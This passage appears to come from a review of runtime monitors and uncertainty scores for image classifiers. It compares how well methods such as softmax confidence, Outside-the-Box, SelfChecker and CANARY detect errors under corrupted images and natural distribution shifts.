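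Real supervisors also ranked differently on the two tasks. Guérin and colleagues compared six of them in pairs across the 54 scenarios, once on detecting unfamiliar pictures and once on detecting errors. One of the six, Outside-the-Box, accepts a picture only if the network's internal features for it fall within the ranges recorded for training pictures. It clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such clear lead in detecting unfamiliar pictures.

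Their argument affects which training pictures developers use to fit a supervisor. A supervisor meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs should learn to accept all training pictures, but one meant to catch errors should learn to accept only those the classifier gets right. One of the classifiers misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, but these were often outliers that stretched the accepted ranges. When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified pictures, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, and the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at 68%.

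Counting errors works well for changes that testers can reproduce and label, but it cannot show how a supervisor will handle a change that the test left out. The opposing argument is based on this limitation.

### When rejecting the unfamiliar makes sense

A classifier may happen to be right on an unfamiliar input without giving its operators any reason to rely on it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) defend rejecting such inputs as a precaution. Their example is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft and is specified only for clear daylight. If it often finds the runway in fog too, that is a bonus, because its designers did not train it for fog, and a cautious system may still hand over to the pilot.

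In Anthony and Kamnitsas's experiments with edited pictures, some diagnoses were right only when the ruler or annotation was present. Rejecting predictions with low softmax confidence improved accuracy, but it also increased the share of these diagnoses among the accepted predictions on images with artefacts. Failure detection counts them as successes, although they could become errors at a hospital where rulers appear in different kinds of picture.

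Dario and colleagues compared two monitors for the runway network. The input monitor computes four properties of an image (brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor resembles Outside-the-Box and checks the network's internal features for each detected runway. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway or marks it in the wrong place. The task is object detection rather than classification, but the decision to accept or reject is the same.

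They report results as shares of all images. We converted them into shares of errors caught and false alarm rates:

| Images | Share with errors | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: false alarm rate | Error monitor: errors caught | Error monitor: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Fog, strongest | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
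| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

In fog, defocus blur and noise, the input monitor caught nearly all errors because it rejected nearly all images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. If one image in 100 shows heavy fog, rejecting all foggy images discards about 0.7 correct outputs and 0.3 wrong ones per 100 images. That could be worthwhile for a landing aircraft with a pilot on board.

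The precaution depends on how good the monitor is, however, and this one hardly reacted to medium frosted-glass blur, even though the blur almost doubled the error rate. On unaltered images it rejected about a fifth of both the correct and the wrong outputs, so rejecting images at random would have worked as well. Dario and colleagues say the monitors reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

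The error monitor was better on unaltered images but became worse than random rejection under strong noise, where it rejected 46% of the correct outputs and only 6% of the wrong ones. This is probably because the network often detected no runway in the noisy images, so the monitor had no detection to check. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system should first filter out clearly unfamiliar images and then check the remaining outputs for errors. Anthony and Kamnitsas also recommend combining both kinds of score. In their tests, applying a Mahalanobis threshold and then a softmax threshold removed many of the images with artefacts and left more accurate predictions, but also increased the number of rejections.

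Each stage of a combined supervisor still needs its own score. The first stage should reject inputs from conditions that the developers have decided not to allow, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. The second should reject misclassified inputs among those that remain, which include mildly corrupted ones. A single AUROC for "unusual or wrong" inputs would hide a failure at either stage.

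### Monitors that read the network's internals

Feature-based scores did poorly at finding errors on the medical images, but this may not be true of every method that uses a network's internal values. SelfChecker, which software engineers designed to predict errors, compares those values with the network's own prediction. For each layer, it estimates which neuron values are typical of each class in the training data. For a new image, it finds the class that best fits the values at each layer. If that class differs from the final prediction for most of the selected layers, it raises an alarm.

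DeepInfer, another such monitor, needs almost no example data for its analysis. It starts from a condition that the network's output should meet and works backwards through the weights to derive conditions on the inputs, such as a range for a loan applicant's age. It predicts an error if a new input's violations of these conditions exceed thresholds set using validation data.

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to replicate the published results of both. On the one network that SelfChecker's developers had released, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80% accuracy, SelfChecker caught 64% of the errors with a 3% false alarm rate, almost exactly as first published. The softmax supervisor in Weiss and Tonella's CIFAR-10 experiment caught about half of the errors at a 10% false alarm rate. The networks differ, so this is only a rough comparison,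 but it suggests that disagreement between layers is a better sign of error than distance from the training data.

Pinconschi and colleagues replicated only some of DeepInfer's results. Its developers had tested it on 29 networks that process tabular data. The results for diabetes and house prices matched, but those for bank marketing and credit risk did not. Pinconschi and colleagues found that different networks had separate scripts, one of which lacked part of the code, and that some results depended on values stored in a file.

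SelfChecker crashed on tables and DeepInfer crashed on images, so Pinconschi and colleagues modified both before comparing them. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect error detection and 0 for random guessing. They report 0.68 for SelfChecker on CIFAR-10 and 0.63 for DeepInfer, and call the two equally good.

The second figure is doubtful. The published counts for DeepInfer imply that the CIFAR-10 network made 4,401 errors, but it made 1,955. The counts of "true" positives and "true" negatives add up to 8,045, exactly the number of correct predictions. The labels "true" and "false" therefore probably record whether the network was right, when they should record whether the alarm was right. If so, DeepInfer caught 76% of the errors but also rejected 49% of the correct predictions, which gives a coefficient of about 0.22. Many of the counts for SelfChecker on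 tables also conflict with the networks' error totals, so the reported averages on tables, 0.41 for DeepInfer and 0.33 for SelfChecker, are no more reliable.

SelfChecker's accuracy requires a lot of time and memory. It took 32 minutes and about 40 gigabytes of memory to analyse the CIFAR-10 network, then another 23 minutes to check 10,000 images, or 0.14 seconds per image.

SelfChecker's developers, Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, write in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* that the original version works only when inputs have shifted little from the training data. Their extended version, SelfChecker++, responds to an alarm by generating a similar image that fits the training data better and classifying that one instead. Across three network designs and four image datasets, SelfChecker++ caught 63% of errors with a false alarm rate of 6%.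 Pinconschi and colleagues also expect such monitors to work mainly on inputs that resemble the training data, and their tests included no corrupted images. SelfChecker's good result on CIFAR-10 therefore belongs in the "unchanged input" row of the table, and its ability to tell right from wrong predictions on blurred or noisy photographs has yet to be tested.

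## Do artificial corruptions predict behaviour under natural shifts?

Most corruption programs apply one known disturbance to a picture without changing its subject or background. A natural shift often changes several things at once. When a hospital starts using a classifier trained on another hospital's X-rays, the scanner, its settings, the patients and their diseases are all different. Blur or noise also can't turn a picture of a familiar kind of skin lesion into a picture of a kind that was missing from the training data.

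Corrupted images are convenient, so researchers still use them as a substitute for natural shifts. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), for example, applies the ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity "to simulate realistic distribution shifts". A developer might want to use such a substitute to estimate how well a supervisor will work after a natural shift and to choose which score to use.

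### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on both kinds of shift in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. It covers six image datasets:

| Training images | Changed test images |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 corruptions at five severities; images from other datasets |
| CIFAR-100 | the same, plus unfamiliar subclasses |
| SVHN (house numbers) | digits left out of training; images from other datasets |
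| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes) | unfamiliar subclasses |
| iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras) | new camera locations; species left out of training |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | a new hospital |

For the subclass test on CIFAR-100, the researchers grouped the classes into 19 broader ones and left one original class out of each group during training. For example, a network trained on four kinds of flower then had to recognise a fifth kind as a flower.

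They tested 12 scores with convolutional networks and nine with vision transformers. Most of the scores use the softmax output or the logits, from either a single pass or 50 dropout passes. Three need special training. ConfidNet extends the classifier and learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain and uses the value of that option as the score. A method by DeVries and Taylor trains the classifier to output its own confidence. They added the Mahalanobis distance for the transformers.

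Special training can change the classifier's accuracy as well as the score, so Jaeger and colleagues evaluated both together using AURC, the error rate among accepted predictions averaged over all acceptance rates. The table shows AURC times 1,000 for five scores with convolutional networks, where lower values are better.

| Score | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, new subclasses | BREEDS, new subclasses | iWildCam, new locations |
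|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 70 | 289 | 230 | 175 | 70 |
| Dropout, mean softmax | 67 | 269 | 217 | 173 | 66 |
| Largest logit | 88 | 312 | 233 | 188 | 88 |
| Dropout, largest logit | 79 | 279 | 220 | 186 | 79 |
| ConfidNet | 73 | 290 | 232 | 176 | 144 |

No score from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of shifts. The alternatives did best on images from unrelated datasets. For example, when the CIFAR-100 networks received photographs from TinyImageNet, the largest logit had an AURC of 270 and the maximum softmax had 321.

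Jaeger and colleagues also found a rounding problem that may have made softmax look worse in earlier studies. Very confident networks produce top softmax values so close to 1 that they are rounded to exactly 1, which erases their order. For a vision transformer on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit. Developers can avoid the problem by using 64-bit numbers or temperature scaling.

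### Corruptions beside hospital shifts

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, applied the same approach to four medical and biological tasks. They changed brightness, added motion blur and noise, and stretched the images. They also held back images from particular clinics, data collections or laboratory batches (an acquisition shift), or particular forms of a disease (a manifestation shift). These are the AURC values for the maximum softmax, in percent:

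| Images | Unaltered | Corrupted | New source | New form of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cells under a microscope | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | – | 12.1 |

The skin classifier's average error rate among accepted predictions was about 1% on both corrupted images and images from a new clinic. But on lesion types missing from training it was 49%, about as bad as guessing at random between "benign" and "malignant". On the microscope images, the corruptions were much more damaging than a new laboratory batch. Tests on corrupted images can therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of a natural shift.

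Here too, none of the more elaborate scores reliably beat the softmax baseline, although mean softmax over dropout passes was the best overall.

For each kind of shift, the averages hide cases where a method does well on one version of the shift and poorly on another. DeVries and Taylor's method was the best on skin images from a New York hospital but did poorly on those from a Barcelona hospital. On chest X-rays, dropout made results worse when the images were darkened and better when they were brightened. Results from one new hospital, or from one direction of brightness change, therefore may not hold for another.

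*CURE-OOD* (2026), a more recent medical benchmark, covers survival prediction rather than classification. In its tests, the effect of an acquisition shift depended on the task and on which scan setting changed. One effect that was clear under three shifts almost disappeared when slice thickness changed.

### Would a corrupted test set pick the right score?

Neither FD-Shifts nor the medical benchmark reports how closely the ranking of the scores on corrupted images matches their ranking under natural shifts, so we calculated rank correlations from the published AURC values. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The first four rows cover the 12 scores with convolutional networks, and the other rows cover nine scores.

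| Corrupted images | Natural shift | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | BREEDS, new subclasses | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | iWildCam, new locations | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Camelyon17, new hospital | −0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | new source | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | new clinic | 1.00 |
| Skin lesions | new form of disease | −0.56 |
| Cells | new laboratory batch | 0.16 |
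| Lung nodules | new form of disease | 0.82 |

The match is often good but fails badly in three of the nine cases. The perfect match on skin lesions is also weaker than it looks, because five of the nine scores had identical results. The BREEDS, iWildCam and Camelyon17 rows compare different datasets and networks as well as different shifts.

Some of the agreement comes from the classifiers' accuracy, which also affects AURC. If we rank the 12 scores by AUROC instead, the correlation falls to 0.85 for the CIFAR-100 subclasses, 0.52 for BREEDS and 0.36 for iWildCam, though it rises to about 0.5 for Camelyon17. ConfidNet had the best AUROC of the 12 scores on corrupted CIFAR-100 images but the worst at new iWildCam locations, where it reached 0.78, compared with 0.90 for the maximum softmax.

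Results for vision transformers are another reason not to assume that corruptions predict behaviour under natural shifts. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.82, close to the maximum softmax's 0.87. On new subclasses, it dropped to 0.58, while the maximum softmax still reached 0.82.

### Five networks on ImageNet

In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) report a larger comparison that tests each network on both kinds of shift. They evaluated 19 existing scores on ImageNet-C and on three image datasets without artificial corruptions. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. ObjectNet contains household objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong.

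This table shows how well the maximum softmax probability separated right from wrong predictions, measured by AUROC. The ImageNet-C column is our average over the 15 corruption types.

| Network | Unaltered | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Swin-B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
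| ConvNeXt-B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The order of the columns is the same for every network. Tests on corrupted images slightly overestimated how dependable the softmax score was on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and greatly overestimated it on ImageNet-A.

We also calculated how well the order of the 19 scores carried over from one set to another:

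| Network | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C and ObjectNet | ImageNet-R and ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Swin-B | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

For four of the five networks, the two natural sets agreed with each other less than the corrupted set agreed with either of them. Natural shifts therefore differ in kind, and a test set can capture one while missing another. With ConvNeXt-B, for instance, the distance to the nearest training images had an AUROC of about 0.72 on ImageNet-C, 0.84 on ImageNet-R and 0.58 on ObjectNet. With ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance on ImageNet-C (0.42) and ImageNet-R (0.35) but reached 0.80 on ObjectNet. A gap that large is surprising, and someone should repeat the experiment before drawing strong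 conclusions from it.

These correlations are due in large part to scores that do poorly on every dataset. Three scores that reshape the network's internal activations (ASH, ReAct and DICE) did worse than the maximum softmax on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet with every network, so a corrupted set would have been enough to rule them out. It would have been less useful for picking the best score. On ImageNet-R, the best existing score with all five networks was fDBD, which measures how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. It beat the maximum softmax there by 0.01 to 0.04, but on ImageNet-C it trailed the maximum softmax by similar amounts and ranked fifth to seventh.

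This revises the finding that softmax is hard to beat. The finding still holds for corruptions, since none of the 19 scores clearly beat softmax on ImageNet-C across the five networks. On ImageNet-R, seven did so with ConvNeXt-B, though most only narrowly.

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, combines the softmax score with a second score that measures how unusual an image's features are for the predicted class, using only the directions in which the training features vary least. With EfficientNet-B4, the combination raised the AUROC by 0.005 to 0.012 on the four families of corruption and by 0.028 on ImageNet-R. With ViT-B/16, whose softmax score was already good, it raised the AUROC by at most about 0.002 on the corruptions or ImageNet-R.

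In the headline result, CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons. But 375 of those used corrupted inputs, because each network was tested on 75 combinations of corruption type and severity and only two natural datasets. On ImageNet-R, fDBD had a higher AUROC than CANARY with every network. An average over all test conditions mostly reflects performance on the kind of shift with the most conditions, which will usually be the kind a program can generate.

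Two other recent studies support the softmax finding on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Gogulapati found an AUROC of 0.92 for the maximum softmax and 0.82 for the distance from the predicted class. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested a score based on whether a prediction stays the same under six mild changes to the image, such as a small rotation. It did worse than softmax with every family of models, and with one group of convolutional networks it scored 0.057 lower while needing 8 to 15 times as much computation.

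### What corrupted images are good for

The best argument for corruptions is that a tester can raise the severity of one disturbance step by step, keep the original labels, and repeat the test for every new version of the classifier. Natural shifts rarely allow this. Corruptions can also provide more test data. In FD-Shifts, 10,000 CIFAR-100 images yielded 750,000 corrupted ones, while the subclass test had only 11,400 images. Labels for naturally shifted data are sometimes less certain. For the lung nodules, Bungert and colleagues had to average malignancy ratings from four people and choose a cut-off.

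There is also direct evidence that classifiers' responses to artificial corruption carry over to pictures taken with real cameras. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet pictures that others had rephotographed from a screen or print, under many lighting and camera settings. They wanted to predict which pictures a classifier would label correctly at first but get wrong once rephotographed. For each picture, they made 18 corrupted versions and averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.

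With 44 classifiers and mild conditions, the 20% of pictures that looked riskiest by this measure included 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on prints. The 20% that looked riskiest by the classifier's original confidence included 58% and 36%. The measure's information was specific to each picture, since swapping its values between pictures of the same class lowered the AUROC for screens from about 0.85 to 0.55. Under the most extreme print conditions, the measure was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51.

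Of the natural shifts, photographing a picture again is the most similar to blur and noise, because it changes the lighting and the camera but not the subject. The results are not evidence that corruptions would also reveal which unfamiliar skin lesions a classifier will misclassify.

A result on one type of corruption can fail to hold even for other artificial changes. Kalita and Singh's consistency score beat one softmax-type baseline, the gap between the two largest logits, on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, but the gain did not carry over to kinds of shift they had not used to develop the score. If they had tested only on noise, the score would have looked like a general improvement.

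Overlap between the test corruptions and the training data, which Mu and Gilmer demonstrated with shifted digits, is harder to rule out because many current training recipes include random changes that resemble the corruptions. The CIFAR networks in FD-Shifts are fairly safe from this overlap, since they trained on images that were slightly rotated, mirrored or partly covered, and none of these changes is among the 15 corruptions. But the ViT and EfficientNet networks that Shin and Kim tested come from recipes that randomly vary brightness and contrast, which are both ImageNet-C corruptions. This could be one reason the softmax score did better on ImageNet-C than on the natural sets. Testers could check by training the same network with and without those changes and comparing the AUROC on each type of corruption.

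## Why do the scores weaken, and what helps?

A supervisor can fail on changed inputs because its threshold no longer suits the scores or because wrong predictions no longer score higher than right ones. Resetting the threshold helps only if wrong predictions still score higher. Otherwise, the supervisor needs a better score or a better classifier.

### A misplaced threshold or a lost ranking

Suppose correct predictions on clean images have uncertainty scores between 0.1 and 0.3, wrong ones score between 0.4 and 0.6, and the supervisor rejects any prediction scoring above 0.35. If fog adds 0.2 to every score, the supervisor rejects most of the correct predictions, but raising the threshold to 0.55 would separate the two groups again. If fog instead spreads both groups evenly between 0.1 and 0.6, no threshold can separate them.

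In Weiss and Tonella's results, the uncertainty scores' ranking of inputs stayed reliable on corrupted ImageNet photographs, so a higher threshold would have removed the extra false alarms. The ranking got worse on digits, where moving the threshold could only reduce missed errors by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

The ranking also gets worse on CIFAR-10-C. Kalita and Singh report that, for 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the maximum softmax fell from 0.920 on unaltered photographs to 0.835 on corrupted ones. Noise worsened the ranking most. The AUROC of the gap between the two largest logits fell from 0.921 on unaltered photographs to 0.753 on noisy ones, where average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points.

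Developers need labels for some of the new inputs to tell the two problems apart. Without labels, they can still estimate how far accuracy has fallen. One method uses clean images to choose a confidence level, set so that the share of images below it equals the error rate. The share of new images below that level is then the estimated error rate. On CIFAR-10 photographs that Kalita and Singh corrupted themselves, these estimates were off by 4.9 points on average, compared with 9.1 for estimates based on average confidence. An operator could use the method as a warning that the threshold is out of date, but it misses errors made with confidence above the chosen level.

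### How right and wrong predictions come to look alike

Feature collapse, which Weiss and colleagues blamed for weak softmax results, makes many scores fail at once. A network first turns the picture into a list of features, and its last layer turns the features into logits. Suppose a muddy "80" sign produces the same features as a clean "30" sign. The logits and softmax entropy are then the same too, as is any Mahalanobis distance computed from those features. A score can tell the two signs apart only by using the picture itself, an earlier layer or a different network.

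An ensemble helps only if its networks make different mistakes. Suppose each of five networks misreads 20% of signs. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only 0.03% of signs. If mud causes them all to make the same mistakes, they could all give the same wrong label on 20% of signs, and every score based on disagreement would be zero for those signs. Networks are most likely to share mistakes when they use the same features. Kalita and Singh trained five last layers on one fixed network and averaged their outputs, which raised the AUROC only from 0.851 to 0.854. Lehmann and colleagues also found a small benefit when they did the same with satellite images.

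Confident errors can also arise when some classes are more common in the test data than in the training data. Kalita and Singh tested networks on retinal scans in four equally common classes. In the training data, 8% of scans showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, and 47% were normal. One network recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them stayed the same when the image was changed slightly as often as its other answers did.

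To remedy this problem, developers add to each class's logit the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old share. Here the drusen logit rises by ln(0.25/0.08) = 1.14, and the "normal" logit falls by 0.64. Across all the retinal networks, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. Developers need to know the new shares, and estimating them from unlabelled scans worked less well.

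### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a selective classifier falls short of a perfect ranking with the same accuracy. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on all inputs and c the acceptance rate. A perfect ranking accepts every right prediction before any wrong one, so its supervised accuracy is

- 1 if c ≤ a
- a/c if c > a.

The selective classification gap, Δ(c), is the highest possible supervised accuracy at acceptance rate c minus the actual supervised accuracy. For example, a classifier with 80% accuracy that accepts 90% of inputs could reach at most 0.8/0.9 = 0.889. If its supervised accuracy is 0.85, the gap is about 0.04. The area under the gap over all acceptance rates is the excess AURC.

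Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources:

| Source | Meaning | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | errors on accepted inputs that even the best possible classifier would make, because the label is uncertain | cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation error | how much worse the classifier is than the best possible one on accepted inputs | a larger or pretrained network |
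| Ranking error | accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | ensembles, learned error predictors |
| Statistical noise | chance variation from a limited number of test inputs | more validation data |
| Optimization and shift | imperfect training, and inputs that differ from the training data | adapting the network to the new inputs |

Let q(x) be the probability that the classifier's prediction for input x is right. The ranking error is the average q over the inputs that a perfect ranking by q would accept, minus the average q over the inputs that the supervisor accepts. Statistical noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test inputs, so halving it takes four times as many test inputs.

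The sum of the five terms is meant as an upper limit on the gap rather than a breakdown of it. Bayes noise and approximation error, as the table describes them, already add up to the whole error rate on accepted inputs, which is never smaller than the gap.

The published formula for approximation error also does not match its description. For two classes, it is the average of |q(x) − η(x)|, where η(x) is the probability that the true label is 1. If the label is 0 with probability 0.9, a classifier that predicts 0 has q = 0.9 and η = 0.1. The formula gives an error of 0.8, although no classifier could do better. If the label is always 0 and the classifier predicts 1, q and η are both 0, so the formula gives an error of 0. The supposed upper limit can therefore be smaller than the real gap.

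A simpler and exact split divides the gap into the ranking error and the shortfall that would remain if the supervisor ranked inputs perfectly by q. When there is no doubt about the labels, every prediction is either certainly right or certainly wrong, so this shortfall is zero and the whole gap is ranking error. A weak classifier has a wider gap on such data because it has more errors to rank.

Rabanser and Papernot's test of two sizes of Gemma 3, a Google language model, illustrates the effect of accuracy:

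| Exam questions | Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of a random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56% | 0.114 | 0.32 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 69% | 0.091 | 0.26 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 60% | 0.107 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 75% | 0.082 | 0.22 |

The last column follows from the formula −a ln a given earlier. In every row, ranking by the model's confidence falls 35% to 37% of the way from a perfect ranking to a random one. The larger model has a smaller gap because it makes fewer errors, not because its confidence ranks them better.

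On the noisiest quarter of MMLU questions, where people and language models agreed least, the smaller model's excess AURC was 0.316, compared with 0.018 on the easiest quarter. A random score's excess AURC never exceeds 0.37, so confidence hardly ranked the noisiest questions.

Rabanser and Papernot tested shifted inputs using CIFAR-10-C, with its 15 corruptions pooled at each severity, and Camelyon17, with tissue images from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10-C, supervised accuracy fell further below the perfect-ranking curve as severity rose. The gap also widened on images from the new hospital. They conclude that the classifiers become confidently wrong and that abstaining no longer leaves only the easy inputs.

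A wider gap is weak evidence for that conclusion, because lower accuracy can also widen the gap. In Weiss and Tonella's ImageNet experiment, the gap at the threshold for 10% false alarms was 0.10 on unaltered photographs and 0.18 on corrupted ones. But a random score's gap at the same acceptance rates would have grown from 0.20 to 0.43, so the supervisor did slightly better under corruption relative to a random score. The AUROCs from Kalita and Singh are stronger evidence that the ranking gets worse on CIFAR-10-C.

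### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, as noted earlier, keeps the predicted label but can change the order of inputs. At temperature T, the label's confidence is

s = 1 / (1 + Σ exp((z_j − z_top)/T)),

where the sum covers all the other classes. With two classes the sum has a single term, so confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits and the order of inputs never changes. With three or more classes it can change:

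| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −1, −20) | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| (0, −1.8, −1.8) | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The first input has one strong competing class, and the second has two weaker ones. A higher temperature gives weaker competing classes more relative weight, so it lowers the second input's score more.

Such swaps may be fairly common, although Rabanser and Papernot argue that they are rare. They reason that a swap requires the two confidences to be equal at some temperature, which happens only at isolated values of T. But one crossing is enough to reverse a pair at all temperatures beyond it. In this example, the order is reversed at every temperature above the crossing at T = 1.15.

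Temperature scaling can change the order of the scores, but this still brings little benefit. In Kalita and Singh's 48 runs with networks pretrained on ImageNet, the maximum softmax had an average AUROC of 0.876 both with and without temperature scaling, and it changed by no more than 0.001 on any of the four datasets. The new order comes from the same logits, so it adds no evidence about which predictions are wrong.

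Other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives every confidence within a range the same corrected value, so predictions at 0.91 and 0.99 may become tied. Rabanser and Papernot cite earlier work in which binning consistently lowered the AUROC, and so did rescaling each class's logit separately. They advise against using either method for selective classification.

### Averaging several predictions

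The next table compares how well several remedies and the maximum softmax distinguish wrong predictions from right ones, measured by AUROC. The baseline scores vary because they come from different networks.

| Remedy | Images | Maximum softmax | Remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over shifted and mirrored copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.939 | Kalita and Singh |
| Training for radius, radius as score | CIFAR-10 | 0.898 | 0.959 | *RAT* |
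| Training for radius, radius as score | ImageNet | 0.864 | 0.847 | *RAT* |
| Agreement under six small changes | CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | Kalita and Singh |
| Agreement under six small changes | CIFAR-10-C | 0.835 | 0.828 | Kalita and Singh |
| Softmax, entropy and distance combined | CIFAR-10 | 0.923 | 0.881 | Gogulapati |

Ensembles of complete networks have the most consistent support. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on unaltered images, an ensemble of five separately trained networks reduced the gap more than temperature scaling or self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training. Weiss and Tonella also ranked ensembles first overall, though the ensembles did not help on corrupted digits.

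In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) proposes saving copies of one network at intermediate stages of its training and measuring how much their predictions disagree. This takes only one training run rather than one per network, but every saved copy still has to process each input. The copies probably also share more errors than separately trained networks do, because they come from the same run.

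Averaging over slightly altered copies of an image needs only one network. Among Kalita and Singh's methods that use altered copies, only averaging beat the maximum softmax on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. With 13 other networks, averaging and the maximum softmax both scored 0.865.

### Training for a larger robust radius

The robust radius, the score from *RAT*, is the size of the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted label, measured at the most altered pixel. Wrong predictions tend to have smaller radii. Computing the exact radius is infeasible for modern networks, so the method estimates it by finding the direction of change that most reduces support for the predicted label, then searching for the shortest step in that direction that changes the label.

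Ordinary adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it, enlarges the radii of both right and wrong predictions. In a test with a small network, it raised the median radius from 0.0009 to 0.0033 for right predictions and from 0.0002 to 0.0005 for wrong ones, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.83. Radius-aware training therefore treats the two groups differently. The network also trains on a harder version of each training picture it classifies correctly and an easier version of each one it gets wrong. This is meant to move right predictions away from the boundary between classes while letting wrong ones stay near it.

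On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, catching 95% of the errors made by the larger of two networks with the maximum softmax also meant rejecting 59% of its correct predictions. With radius-aware training and the radius as the score, that figure fell to 14%. Most of the gain did not depend on treating correct and incorrect predictions differently during training. With the radius as the score, the AUROC was 0.926 after standard training, 0.955 after ordinary adversarial training and 0.959 after radius-aware training. The last two differ by less than the variation between runs.

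On ImageNet, however, the radius did worse than softmax. The retraining itself helped slightly, as softmax scored 0.868 on the retrained network and 0.864 on the original. The search handled only 60 images a second, compared with 952 for softmax, but replacing it with a straight-line estimate raised this to 825 and lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 by only 0.001.

### Agreement under small changes

Kalita and Singh also explain mathematically why their consistency score, which checks whether a label survives slight changes to the picture, usually adds so little to softmax. If a change alters the label, then

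g ≤ √2 · d,

where g is the gap between the two largest logits for the original picture and d is the distance the whole list of logits moves. With a gap of 3, the logits have to move by at least 2.12. The supervisor already knows the gap, so agreement adds information only if right and wrong predictions with the same gap tend to move by different distances.

Kalita and Singh sorted unaltered pictures into ten groups by gap. Within these groups, the distance moved separated correct from incorrect classifications with an AUROC of only 0.515, barely better than chance.

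Noise is the exception. A score based only on how predictions changed after blurring reached an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 0.753 for the logit gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label caused by the noise is likely to change. Classifying the blurred picture therefore provides evidence that the original logits lacked.

To use this evidence, a developer has to know that noise is coming. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine agreement with confidence and measured how much agreement raised the AUROC on noisy pictures:

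| Labelled examples used to train the combination | Change in AUROC on noisy pictures |
|---|---|
| the same type of noise | +0.13 |
| other corruptions, including other types of noise | +0.067 |
| unaltered pictures only | +0.009 |
| blur, weather and digital corruptions only | +0.002 |

Adding agreement lowered the AUROC by 0.046 in a test on blur after training on the other corruption families. Stronger changes to the picture did not help either. At the highest of five strengths, the agreement score's AUROC on unaltered photographs fell to 0.755.

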